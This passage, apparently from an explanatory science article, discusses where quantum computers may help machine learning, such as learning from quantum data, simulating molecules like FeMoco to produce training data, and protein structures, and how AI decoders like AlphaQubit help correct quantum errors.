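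The case for quantum computers is much stronger when the data come from quantum systems. In 2022 Google's quantum group and several universities showed that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a quantum state from exponentially fewer examples than any method that measures each example separately. It stores several copies of the state and measures them together, which reveals patterns that separate measurements destroy. Faster chips can't close this gap, because the separate measurements don't collect that information.

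The group demonstrated the advantage on a real machine without error correction. To use it on a new material or a dark-matter detector, for example, scientists would still need sensors that pass quantum states to the computer intact. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the advantage carries over to language or images, which reach the computer as ordinary data.

The strongest demonstration since then is a 2025 calculation on Google's Willow. The machine ran a quantum system forwards, disturbed one part of it, and ran it backwards to see how far the disturbance had spread. Spiropulu and Neven call this the first task relevant to AI on which a quantum computer has beaten supercomputers. Google's group and researchers at Berkeley used a related method to infer details of the shapes of small organic molecules from magnetic resonance data. IBM reports a similar gain from its work with the company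 Algorithmiq on simulating a quantum material. IBM estimates that an ordinary computer would need 240 times as much memory for the latest version of the simulation as for the previous one.

Decoded Quantum Interferometry, an algorithm published in 2025, offers a theoretical exponential speed-up for optimisation. Its best results are for highly structured mathematical problems, and nobody has yet linked them to training AI.

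The most practical use of a quantum computer in machine learning may be to produce chemistry data for ordinary AI. Chemists already train neural networks to predict how atoms pull on one another, which is much quicker than solving the equations of quantum mechanics each time. A network can't be more accurate than its training data, and the approximations used to produce that data fail for molecules whose electrons strongly affect one another, such as FeMoco. A quantum computer could supply accurate data for these molecules.

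Calculating a molecule's energy avoids most of the obstacles above. A short list of atoms describes the problem, so there is hardly any data to load. The answer is a single number, which is easy to read out, and for some molecules the speed-up may be exponential.

The main difficulty is producing enough training data. At the rate Proctor and colleagues estimate, one machine would take five days to compute one energy for FeMoco and 137 years to compute 10,000. Smaller molecules would take less time. A developer would probably use the quantum computer for a few hundred hard cases and train the network mostly on data that takes less computation to produce.

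Spiropulu and Neven also hope quantum computers will provide data on protein structures. Researchers took 50 years to build the Protein Data Bank, which made it possible for AI to predict how proteins fold. It is short of proteins attached to cell membranes, on which magnetic resonance often fails. Quantum computers might be able to interpret magnetic resonance signals that are too complicated for ordinary methods.

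### What AI is doing for quantum computers

AI is already helping to build quantum computers. A decoder, which uses the results of a quantum computer's error checks to work out what went wrong, has to keep up with those checks, or errors pile up faster than the machine can correct them. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a decoder that uses the type of neural network found in language models, made fewer mistakes than the best decoders people had designed. Its developers could produce unlimited training data by simulating errors.

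Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural decoders only on a simulation of Helios, then used them on the real machine without more training. The neural decoders took a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time the machine takes to perform one. The most accurate decoder was generally too slow to use during a calculation. At distance 5, it left 17 errors in 21,600 runs, compared with 29 and 37 for the neural decoders. At distance 7, there were too few errors to tell the decoders apart.

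Google's group also uses AI to tune its chips and is exploring ways to design them with AI. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to find shorter quantum programs. Better algorithms have already reduced the computing resources needed for some quantum chemistry calculations by many factors of ten, according to Gundlach and colleagues. AI could probably speed up work on algorithms quickly, since it takes place on ordinary computers. Improvements to the physical machines will take longer, because engineers have to build and cool each new chip before they can test it.
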